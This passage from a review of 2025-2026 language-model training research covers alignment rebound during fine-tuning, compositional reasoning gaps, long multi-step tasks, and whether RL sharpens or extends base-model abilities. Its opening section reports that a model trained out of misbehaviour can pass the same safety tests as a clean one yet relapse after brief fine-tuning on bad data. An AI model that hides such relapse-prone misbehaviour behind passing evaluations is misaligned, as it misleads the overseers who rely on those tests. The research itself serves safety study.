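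*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the training examples that pull an aligned model back most toward its pre-trained behavior are those where the model's prediction differs most from the training answer.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reply that a pull towards pre-training is only part of the explanation. They split the effect of each SFT step on alignment into a push from the new data and a *rebound* that depends on the model's present state. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound at one point in an answer is

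$$-p^{+}\sum_i (a_i)^2 + p^{-}\sum_i (b_i)^2$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the probability that the model will go on to give an aligned answer, and $p^{-}$ is the probability that it won't. The $a_i$ are the next-token probabilities among aligned answers, and the $b_i$ are the next-token probabilities among the other answers. A negative total pushes the model away from alignment. The sum of squares is 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0.1 if it is spread equally over ten tokens.

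Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time, and its other answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. If its aligned answers always begin with the same token, the rebound at that point is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If they are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the rebound is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. The theory therefore predicts that alignment will last better if its training data is varied. It also predicts that a badly behaved model will rebound towards good behaviour.

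Experiments on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters agreed with both predictions. Models trained on safe answers written from a fixed template became unsafe faster than models trained on varied ones, even when the later training was unrelated to safety. Models trained to misbehave recovered after a few steps of training on ordinary data. Huang, Chen and Dong could not measure the forces in models of this size, so the results fit the theory but do not confirm its mechanism.

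They also found that reversing fine-tuning does not simply return a model to its pre-trained state. They trained models towards one behaviour, trained them away from it until they matched their original scores, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. A model that developers have trained out of misbehaviour can therefore pass the same tests as one that never misbehaved, yet start misbehaving again after only a few steps of training on bad data.

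## Why do models still fall short on harder problems?

Forgetting explains some of a finished model's failures, but many problems were already beyond the base model. The model may lack a fact or a skill, or it may have every skill it needs but never have combined them. The solution may take so many steps that the model usually gets one wrong, or the problem may look unlike anything in the training data. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a test score alone isn't enough to tell which one applies.

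### Difficulty depends on the model

Problems that people find easy are often hard for models, and the reverse. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote hundreds of short everyday tasks and had four people attempt each one without tools. The people were most accurate on tasks about pictures (84%) and least accurate on maths and rule-following (76%). Eighteen recent models showed the opposite order, with 83% on pictures and 98% on maths. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did very well at counting objects, where the models were weak. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. (The models saw a smaller, filtered set of the tasks, so only the order of the categories is comparable.)

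The size of a problem doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for a model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports tests of strong models from 2025 on several families of logic proof. Scores varied widely between families, and some of the easier families had larger problems.

Researchers who train models often define a problem's difficulty by the model's own success rate. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers from a 1-billion-parameter model for each of about 80,000 school maths problems. They called a problem easy if at least 16 of the answers were correct and hard if at most 8 were. By this definition, a problem can be hard for an early checkpoint and easy for a later one.

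### Facts the model knows but can't combine

A model may know that Hamlet was a prince of Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen, yet answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 such chains of two facts. Together, the models answered 119 of the 120 single-fact questions correctly, but each got only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions right. Researchers call this the compositionality gap. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that the network often retrieves the linking fact, here Denmark, but then doesn't use it in its higher layers.

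To find the cause, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) gave each of the 100,000 people in Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies a friend and an enemy. Every person had five varied and shuffled biographies, which had been enough to make single facts usable. For one group of people, the pre-training text also contained sentences that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of that group and tested it on the rest and on everyone outside the group.

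Without the combining sentences, the model answered about 97% of single-fact questions and 1% of two-fact questions. With the best mixture of combining sentences, it answered 76% of two-fact questions about people in the group but still only 1% about people outside it. No mixture helped with three-fact questions. The model had apparently learned to combine facts about particular people, but not a method it could apply to anyone. Combining sentences that named the friend as a step toward the birthday had no effect on their own, while sentences that left the name out, as the test questions did, raised accuracy to 54%.

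Karmim and colleagues argue that a larger model would not help, because it would be missing the same training signal, and they found no improvement between 124 million and 774 million parameters. Those models are tiny, though, and a later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series *Physics of Language Models* suggests that scale does eventually matter a little. Its test prompt gives three people's birth years, states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those others was born. Most models did no better than chance, which is one in three. Only the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, began to do better, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

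All these tests require an immediate answer. A model that is allowed to write out its reasoning can first write "Denmark" and then recall the capital of the country it has just named. This makes combining facts much easier by replacing one hard step with a chain of easy ones, but a chain can fail in ways that a single step can't.

### Long chains of steps

If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake 67% of the time and 100 steps 13% of the time. A model can therefore fail at most long problems even though it rarely gets any single step wrong.

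Practice on single steps does less to fix this than one might expect. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used tasks in which a model updates a data structure, such as a list. A single step might insert 4 into [1, 2, 3] at position 2, giving [1, 2, 4, 3] because positions start at zero. A sequence would continue by deleting the number at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by RL on either single steps or sequences, using problems of length 5 to 10, and tested them on lengths up to 30.

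Training on single steps improved single steps but hardly improved sequences. Training on sequences improved both. He, Li and colleagues then made the sequences harder in two ways:

- **Switching.** When the sequences mixed insertions and deletions, the model trained on single steps did little better than the untrained one. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters from two other families behaved the same way.
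- **Branching.** Some tasks split into parts that the model has to solve separately and then merge, so it must go back to results it wrote much earlier. All the models were almost perfect at the single steps of these tasks. On whole tasks, the model trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew, and the one trained on whole tasks did much better but also declined steeply.

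They explain the asymmetry with a bound on how often a model fails a task of $T$ steps:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C_T \cdot \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's error rate on the single-step training problems. $C_T$ measures how poorly those problems represent the situations that come up during a full solution, and it is never less than $T$. With 20 steps and an error rate of 2%, a perfect match gives $C_T = 20$, so the model fails on at most 40% of full solutions. If some situation is five times as common in full solutions as in the training problems, $C_T$ is at least 100, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Branching is worse because a model may have to choose between two possible next steps, and no single-step problem contains that choice. Even a perfect score on single steps then doesn't show how the model will choose.

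Training on sequences has limits too. Models trained this way improved only modestly on tasks that needed a new skill, such as working in several dimensions or turning a story about appointments into a search tree.

### Complete solutions and component skills

A developer needs to know which of these problems a weak base model has before choosing how to train it. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring two things before RL begins.

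A researcher can measure coverage, which Qu calls "full-solution support", by sampling many answers to each problem and calculating pass@k at the largest practical k. They should also read some of the correct answers to check that they aren't lucky guesses. A model that never solves a problem in these samples may still have a tiny probability of solving it, so pass@k shows only whether correct solutions are common enough to find in k attempts.

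The other is how well the model performs each component skill. The researcher breaks a correct solution into steps and tests the model on each one separately, giving it the correct intermediate result and telling it which operation to perform. The score for the problem is the lowest success rate among the steps, because the weakest skill limits the whole solution. If the model succeeds at three required skills 99%, 95% and 30% of the time, the score is 30%.

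These measurements lead to three cases:

| Case | Can sampling find complete solutions? | Does the model have the skills? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Yes | Yes | Ordinary RL, which makes the successful solutions more likely |
| Composition-limited | Rarely or never | Yes | Worked examples of the combination, easier problems first, or rewards for partial progress, so that RL has successes to reward |
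| Acquisition-limited | Rarely or never | No | Mid-training, SFT or distillation to teach the missing skills before RL |

A fourth combination, in which a model solves the problem but fails the tests of its component skills, usually points to a fault in the measurement. The model may have used a different method, memorised the answer, or found a shortcut. The boundaries between the cases are also loose, and Qu gives no rule for where to draw them. A solution that turns up once in five attempts and one that turns up once in 100,000 both count as amplification, but the second is far harder for RL to learn from.

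Another check is to give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and see whether it can finish. If it solves 5% of problems alone but 70% when it starts from the third step, the gap suggests that it struggles to find or connect the steps but can carry out the later ones.

Qu tested the framework on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. *Rotate* moves the first digit to the end, and *add* raises the first digit by three, wrapping round after nine. Rotating 47210 gives 72104, and adding then gives 02104. Each test problem required two to four operations and used both kinds. Before RL, Qu gave copies of each model different supervised training. Some copies learned only to rotate, and others learned both operations. Some copies in each group then saw 100 or 300 worked examples of combined operations. All the copies then went through the same RL, which rewarded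 only completely correct solutions.

The table gives the percentage of new problems solved in a single attempt, before and after RL (averaged over three RL runs).

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotate only, 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotate only, 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
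| Rotate and add | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotate and add, 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Rotate and add, 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

The three models that had learned both operations performed each one almost perfectly by itself. But none of them solved any of the 150 problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each, and RL left two of the models at zero because it had no correct attempts to reward. After seeing only 100 worked examples of combined problems, all three models began to solve some, and RL then raised their scores by 27 to 43 points.

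Gemma seems to be an exception, since RL took it from 0 to 47.6% without any worked combinations. Qu found that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems used for RL at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes, perhaps one in 20,000 attempts, were apparently enough for learning to start. Zero coverage on a test set therefore doesn't prove that RL will fail, because RL samples from other problems and makes many more attempts.

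The experiment supports coverage as a predictor much more strongly than the measurement of component skills. Models that had learned only to rotate, and then saw 300 combinations, used addition correctly inside some complete solutions but failed almost every test of addition alone. Measured skill also did not help predict the result of RL when coverage was similar. Before RL, the Qwen2.5 model with rotation and 300 combinations solved 9.3% of problems within 64 attempts, and the one with both skills and 100 combinations solved 7.3%. After RL, they scored 39.9% and 31.1%. Qu accepts that adding the skill measurement has not yet been shown to improve on coverage alone as a predictor.

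Component skills did matter earlier, because they made coverage much easier to acquire. After the same 300 combinations, the Qwen3 model that had learned both operations solved 75.1% of problems before RL, while the one that had learned only rotation solved 0.3%. These results come from a very small setting, with two operations, at most four steps, and only 22 possible sequences that use both operations. By contrast, a real maths problem can have many solutions and no agreed list of component skills.

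### Problems graded by number of operations

Arithmetic word problems are closer to real reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) uses problems generated by a program to control their difficulty exactly. A problem might describe how the numbers of animals in several zoos depend on one another and ask for one of the numbers. Its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. A solution counts as correct only if the answer and every intermediate step are right, so lucky guesses can't raise pass@128.

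Zhang and colleagues pre-trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the models could solve nearly all problems of that length. They sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran RL on problems from one range of difficulty at a time. The average reward barely rose when the problems were too easy or too hard (17 to 20 operations). RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations worked best, and increased the share of problems solved within 128 attempts even among the longer ones. They call this range the "edge of competence". The range shifts as the model improves, so they suggest re-testing the pool of problems and replacing those that have become easy.

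In another experiment, they kept RL fixed on problems with 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of fairly hard problems (8 to 10 operations) in pre-training from 0.1% to 50%. RL helped most when the share was 20%, raising pass@128 on the longest problems (15 to 20 operations) by more than 22 points.

This doesn't mean that developers should limit hard problems in pre-training to a fifth. More of them consistently gave a better model both before and after RL, and the gain shrank because the base model had already learned much of what RL would have taught. The practical lesson is that RL extends what the model can do when pre-training has taken it part of the way. (Whether this amounts to creating a new ability is a separate dispute.)

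Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of a problem's length from that of its distance from the training data. They pre-trained models on problems of every length about zoos, mixed with a small share of two-operation problems about schools. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems. When school problems made up none or only 0.1% of the pre-training text, RL failed to improve the model on them. When they made up 1%, RL worked even on school problems with 20 operations. That 1% was 100 million of the 10 billion tokens, so the model needed quite a lot of simple text about schools, but no long school problems, in pre-training.

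Even less text was enough if it was more varied. When the 0.1% covered school problems of every length, RL on zoo problems alone also improved the model on school problems. An unfamiliar setting seems to be a much smaller obstacle than an unfamiliar operation, as long as pre-training included the setting at all.

The researchers also tested how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between mid-training on worked solutions and RL, with both stages using mainly problems of 11 to 14 operations. Spending 20% on RL gave the best single-attempt scores on problems of that length, while 80% was best for problems with 15 to 20 operations. This agrees with Qu's result that a little supervision on whole solutions prepares a model for RL, though the best amount depends on how much longer the target problems are than the training problems.

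### More relevant data or a larger model

If a model is too weak for RL to help, a developer could pre-train a bigger one or add relevant text. Bansal and colleagues compared the two. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of which were maths, and applied RL directly to its checkpoints without any SFT. On GSM8K, the grade-school problems, this worked surprisingly early. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RL raised the single-attempt score from about 2% to about 18%. (Before 10 billion tokens it worked only with some random seeds, and the researchers report the runs that succeeded.)

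On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, RL alone improved results less and still did worse than the usual SFT followed by RL. So the researchers pre-trained two more models. One had 4 billion parameters and was trained on the same 50 billion tokens. The other had 1 billion parameters and was trained on an extra 10 billion tokens of maths-heavy text, mixed in throughout pre-training.

The larger, 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the original both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL than the original did. Training on extra maths text substantially increased the gain, and RL on the resulting model matched SFT. Pre-training the larger model took more than three times as much compute as training on the extra text.

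The comparison puts the larger model at a disadvantage, because it had only 12.5 tokens per parameter, below the 20 that the Chinchilla rule recommends. In EvoLM, the 4-billion-parameter model drew clearly ahead of the smaller one only when it had more text to learn from. The extra text was also very similar to the test. More than a billion of its tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, so part of what Bansal and colleagues measured is the benefit of training on data closer to the test. They also compare how much each model gained from RL, not which model ended up best.

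Within those limits, the result fits the other experiments. Extra parameters don't add worked solutions to the training text, and in both the Qu and Zhang studies, worked solutions gave the models successes for RL to reward. Bansal and colleagues also compared 64 attempts at each problem during RL with 5. The model learned more from each problem with 64 attempts, but both versions reached similar final scores, even when trained on the problems Bansal and colleagues had classed as hard. They limit their conclusions to models of 1 and 4 billion parameters and say that frontier models remain to be tested.

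### When strong models fail easy problems

The strongest models of late 2026 solve research problems in mathematics, so they have much less trouble with long chains of reasoning than the models above. They still fail on some tasks that most people can do in about a minute. *Humanity's First Exam* collects 544 of these. One is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Others involve solving an altered version of a well-known riddle or giving a list in an unusual order.

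Kelly and colleagues arranged the prompts in 136 families of four, each with the same logic but different details. They sampled six answers per prompt and counted how often a model would get every prompt in a family right four times in a row. If $c_j$ of the six answers to prompt $j$ are correct, the score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

This strict measure applies pass^k to a family of four related prompts at once. A model that answers all 24 correctly scores 100%, but one mistake lowers its score for that family to 5/15, or 33%.

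| Model | Single attempt | All 16 attempts in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 attempts to succeed. If errors had fallen at random, a model with a 97% success rate on single attempts would have scored only about 61% on that measure. The errors were therefore concentrated in a small number of prompts. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the models made few mistakes on the other three.

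Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the underlying ability, because each of the top five solved at least one prompt in every family. That test is lenient, since solving one of four prompts doesn't show that a model can solve the other three. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, which looks more like a missing skill than carelessness. The prompts were chosen because some earlier model had failed on them, so the error rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

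About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for instance by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning hardly helped with these errors, because it doesn't correct a count that was wrong at the start. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on pictures. In Qu's terms, the model already had the component skills for the maths tasks, and writing out more steps let it use them reliably.

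Another 8% of wrong answers came from prompts that resembled something familiar. The models gave the standard answer to a well-known riddle even though the prompt had changed its key condition, or they accepted a false premise. These problems were so close to the training data that a strong memory of the usual answer outweighed the words in the prompt.

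## Does reinforcement learning extend what pre-training gave, or only sharpen it?

After reinforcement learning (RL), a model usually gets more questions right on the first try, but researchers disagree about what has changed. RL may only *sharpen* the model, so that it more often gives correct answers it already gave occasionally. Or it may *extend* the model, so that it solves problems it could not have solved before in any practical number of attempts. The answer affects how developers should divide computing power between RL and the earlier stages of training, because if RL only sharpens, the earlier stages have to supply every solution the finished model can find.

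### How a model learns from checked answers

When a model writes $n$ answers $y_i$ to a problem $x$ and each earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong), RL changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The last term is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes answer $y_i$ more probable.

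Algorithms used in practice add refinements. GRPO, which most of the studies below use, also scales the weights by how much the rewards vary within the group. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward and uses that prediction instead of the group average. It also limits how much one update can change a token's probability.

If all the answers are wrong, or all are right, $r_i - \bar r$ is zero for each of them and the weights don't change. RL therefore learns from a problem only when the group contains both kinds, and the chance of that depends on how often the model solves the problem:

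| Model's success rate on the problem | Chance that 16 answers include both right and wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it learns from that problem in about one group of attempts out of 600. But RL can improve a model on a problem it never solves during training, because the model uses the same weights for every problem. What it learns from problems it sometimes solves may carry over to harder ones. RL can extend what pre-training gave only if this carry-over happens.

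### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by RL. They measured pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two RL-trained models known for strong competition maths began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and still lost the lead. The pattern was the same on programming problems and on maths problems with pictures.

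An invented test with two problems shows how the lines can cross. Before RL, the model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Average over both problems | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 6% | 55% | almost 100% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The real models changed in a similar way. On Minerva, RL increased both the number of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved, while reducing the number it solved in 10% or 20% of attempts. During another RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

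A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach the right answer by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model had one for 23 of 25.

They also tested whether the base model would plausibly have written the RL-trained model's answers. The base model gave those answers low perplexity, about the same as the answers it was most likely to write. This supports the sharpening view, but the test used only two competition problems with 16 answers each.

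Several adjustments to RL failed to close the gap. Raising the number of answers sampled per problem in training from 8 to 32 helped a little, but the base model still solved more problems at large k. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. RL also makes a model's answers less varied, so Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature until the RL-trained model's answers were as varied as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems. By contrast, a model distilled from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every k.

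*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller test of the same idea. It looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, judged by its single most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem from the model before RL, it gave at least one correct answer for each problem, and 23.5% of all its sampled answers were correct. The researchers conclude that short RL mostly brings out existing ability, and that longer RL can add modest improvements in reasoning.

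In EvoLM, Qi and colleagues saw sharpening develop over the course of training. They took a 1-billion-parameter model that had been through continued pre-training on maths and one epoch of SFT, then ran RL on 100,000 new examples for 1 to 32 epochs. Accuracy with a single answer or a majority vote peaked at around 8 to 16 epochs. Pass@16, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, dropped sharply after 4 epochs. Among the problems the model still solved at least once, the share of correct answers kept rising, so it was becoming more reliable on fewer problems.

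They saw much the same when they varied the number of RL examples instead. Single-answer accuracy improved up to about 150,000 to 200,000 examples, while pass@16 levelled off much earlier and then fell. (At 350,000 examples and above, all the scores collapsed for another reason. The model had learned to write answers so long that they often ran past its maximum length.)

Their own figures also show that RL did more than narrow the model. After eight epochs of RL, pass@16 was 45.1% on maths, compared with 34.5% after SFT alone, and 64.9% on out-of-domain tasks, compared with 55.3%. Pass@16 had peaked earlier but was still about ten points above its starting level. That gain doesn't prove that RL extended the model's abilities either, because 16 is a small k. If RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 10%, its pass@16 on that problem rises from 28% to 81%, even though it could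 solve the problem before RL.

### The evidence for extension

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, object that ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting new skills. Similar problems may have appeared in the pre-training data, and the base model may already solve most of them given many attempts (large k), which leaves RL little to add. They therefore designed a task that the model could not have seen before.

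They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". Another moves letters from the front to the end, so moving three letters of "tiheas" gives "eastih". They first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each function separately. The model worked out answers with the definitions in its prompt, and they then used SFT to train it on its own correct answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each name meant.

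Next, Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two halves. They trained the model further on problems from one half and tested it on problems from the other, including problems that applied more functions in a row than any in training. The table compares three kinds of further training.

| Further training | Test problems with two functions | Test problems with three functions |
|---|---|---|
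| RL on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

RL on single functions taught the model to apply each one with about 90% accuracy, but not to combine them. RL on combinations taught it to combine functions, including ones that were not in the RL problems. On problems with four functions, accuracy rose from 1% to 15%. SFT on the same kind of problem did not work, although it also used correct solutions. Yuan and colleagues did not isolate the reason. One difference is that RL also makes wrong answers less probable, including the most common one, which applied one function and ignored the other.

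RL on combinations also changed the model's mistakes. Before it, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored part of the problem, and most of the others misread how the functions fitted together. Afterward, the model never ignored the combination, and most of its failures came from getting a single function wrong.

Yuan and colleagues respond to Yue and colleagues by measuring pass@k on hard problems. On problems with one or two functions, the RL-trained model's advantage shrank as k grew, as the sharpening view predicts. On problems with five functions, its advantage grew from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 points at k = 1,024. Yuan and colleagues call the usual result a "reranking illusion", because a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems averages them into one curve, where the easy problems can hide the growing advantage on the hard ones.

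The new skill transferred to Countdown, a task in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic arithmetic steps of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number problems. After RL on string combinations but not on Countdown, the same model solved 35%. A model that had the RL but had never learned the basic steps failed completely.

Before RL, the model could already solve many two-function problems given a large number of attempts, so there were successes to reward. RL then extended the skill to levels where successes had been very rare. The update rule allows this, which explains why Yuan and colleagues could drop every problem on which all 16 attempts failed and still see progress on problems of that kind.

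Other recent studies found similar gains, though the strength of their evidence varies. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, researchers trained a network from scratch on chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew everything it had seen. RL that rewarded only the final answer let it solve new problems that the pre-trained network rarely solved, even with many more attempts. SFT on the network's own correct answers helped at first and then stalled, as it did for Yuan and colleagues. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that RL in stages took a model to a perfect score on one family of puzzles.

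In *KARL* (2026), a search agent trained with three rounds of RL had a higher best score from two attempts than its base model had from sixteen. Sharpening can produce the same result, so this doesn't prove, as the researchers claim, that RL taught new abilities. In the invented test above, the base model solves problem A within 16 attempts 81% of the time, and the sharpened model solves it within two attempts 99% of the time. To rule out sharpening, the researchers would need to show that the base model still trails after hundreds of attempts.

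### Which problems RL practises on

In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two maths skills separately through RL almost always failed when a problem needed both. This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, but it agrees with the string experiment, in which RL on single functions also failed to teach combinations. He, Li and colleagues, who found the same with data-structure tasks, conclude that practising single requests, such as looking up the weather or updating a calendar, may not be enough for AI agents that use software tools. The agents also need practice on whole tasks in which the result of one request determines the next.

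The results of *Select and Improve* (2026) are in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues, as the researchers note. They ran RL on chains of three to five algebra problems, each of which needed the answer to the one before. RL achieved nothing unless the earlier SFT data had included some chains of two, even though the model could solve each problem separately. A likely explanation is that the string model could sometimes solve the two-function problems it practised on, whereas a model that has never seen a chain may never complete one of three to five problems.

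The string puzzles of Qu support this, since RL there helped only models that could already solve some combined problems. They also show sharpening and extension in one model. Qwen3-1.7B had learned both operations and then seen either 100 or 300 worked combinations:

| Worked combinations before RL | One attempt, before and after RL | Within 64 attempts, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
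| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

With few examples, RL raised both scores a lot, which looks like extension. With more examples, the model could already solve most of the problems within 64 attempts, and RL mainly helped it solve them on the first try, which looks like sharpening.

Results on ordinary maths problems support the same conclusion. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes RL on pairs of existing maths problems, joined so that the model needs the first answer to solve the second. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. The skill therefore carries over to longer chains, but because the scores are averages over eight attempts, they don't show whether the base model could have solved these chains with hundreds of attempts.

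What a model learns from RL also depends on how solutions are structured. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The solution (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) splits evenly into two simple parts, while 8 − (2 × (3 + 1)) nests each calculation inside the next. Models trained by RL learned evenly split solutions first and remained unreliable on solutions that nested to the right, even when the trees had the same number of levels. The models also solved problems with more numbers than those in training and used tree shapes they had not seen before. A single pass@k score would not show this progress or the weakness on right-nested solutions.

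### Chess, move by move

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses chess to trace how RL affects individual choices. A typical position has only a few dozen legal moves, and a strong program can judge each one. In most language tasks, a model can phrase a solution in countless ways, and researchers can check only the final answer.

The models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, went through the same stages as a language model:

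1. **Pre-training.** The models learned to predict the next token in records of online games between people. Four tokens describe each move: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and a marker for special cases such as check.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The models learned to write a reasoning trace before choosing a move. To make the traces, the researchers had a pre-trained model play out several continuations from a puzzle position, merged those that began alike into a tree, and wrote out the tree branch by branch. Each trace ended with the best line of play. The reasoning consisted entirely of chess moves, without words.
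3. **RL.** The models solved puzzles from a set of 156,000, sorted into five levels of difficulty. A model earned a reward only if every one of its moves matched the solution, so one mistake anywhere gave it nothing.

The researchers then measured how probable each legal move was before and after RL, averaging over 128 reasoning traces per position. They first tested whether RL sharpens evenly, meaning that it raises every move's probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For example, squaring probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% gives about 78%, 20% and 2% after rescaling. This never changes the ranking of the moves, so it can't turn a low-ranked move into the most probable one.

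On average, RL did sharpen the models, and more so as training went on. But one power described the changes only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied a lot between positions. The researchers therefore sorted the changes into types, three of which stood out:

| Change | What happens to the moves | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying a correct move | The correct move was already among the model's top three and gains probability | Easy puzzles |
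| Discovering a buried move | The correct move had a probability below 5% and enters the top three | More common on hard puzzles |
| Amplifying a wrong move | The correct move stays outside the top three and the model's favourite wrong move gains probability | More common on hard puzzles |

This helps explain why the larger chess models kept improving at pass@1 while their pass@16 stayed almost flat or even fell slightly. On hard puzzles, RL made some correct moves findable and pushed others further out of reach. More pre-training often raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on RL. (How pre-training predicts the score after RL is a separate result of the same experiments.)

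The researchers don't explain why RL strengthens wrong moves even though it never rewards them. The update rule suggests one reason. A puzzle the model never solves gives no signal, but updates from other puzzles still change its moves on that one, and nothing corrects those changes.

RL also improved the reasoning traces. The models considered more and better candidate moves, and they more often chose the best move they had considered. They did not look further ahead, and they still had difficulty with solutions that required more than five moves.

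This is good evidence against the view that RL only makes a model's most likely answers more frequent, but weaker evidence that RL creates new abilities. With so few legal moves, a correct move with a probability of 2% turns up in about 28% of groups of 16 samples, so RL can find it. A rare solution to a long maths problem may have a probability thousands of times smaller.

### RL on early checkpoints

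Another way to test what RL adds is to apply it to a model that has had little pre-training. When Bansal and colleagues applied RL to their 1-billion-parameter model after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, its single-attempt score on GSM8K rose from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL on that measure, although the model learned only from its own attempts, without worked solutions.

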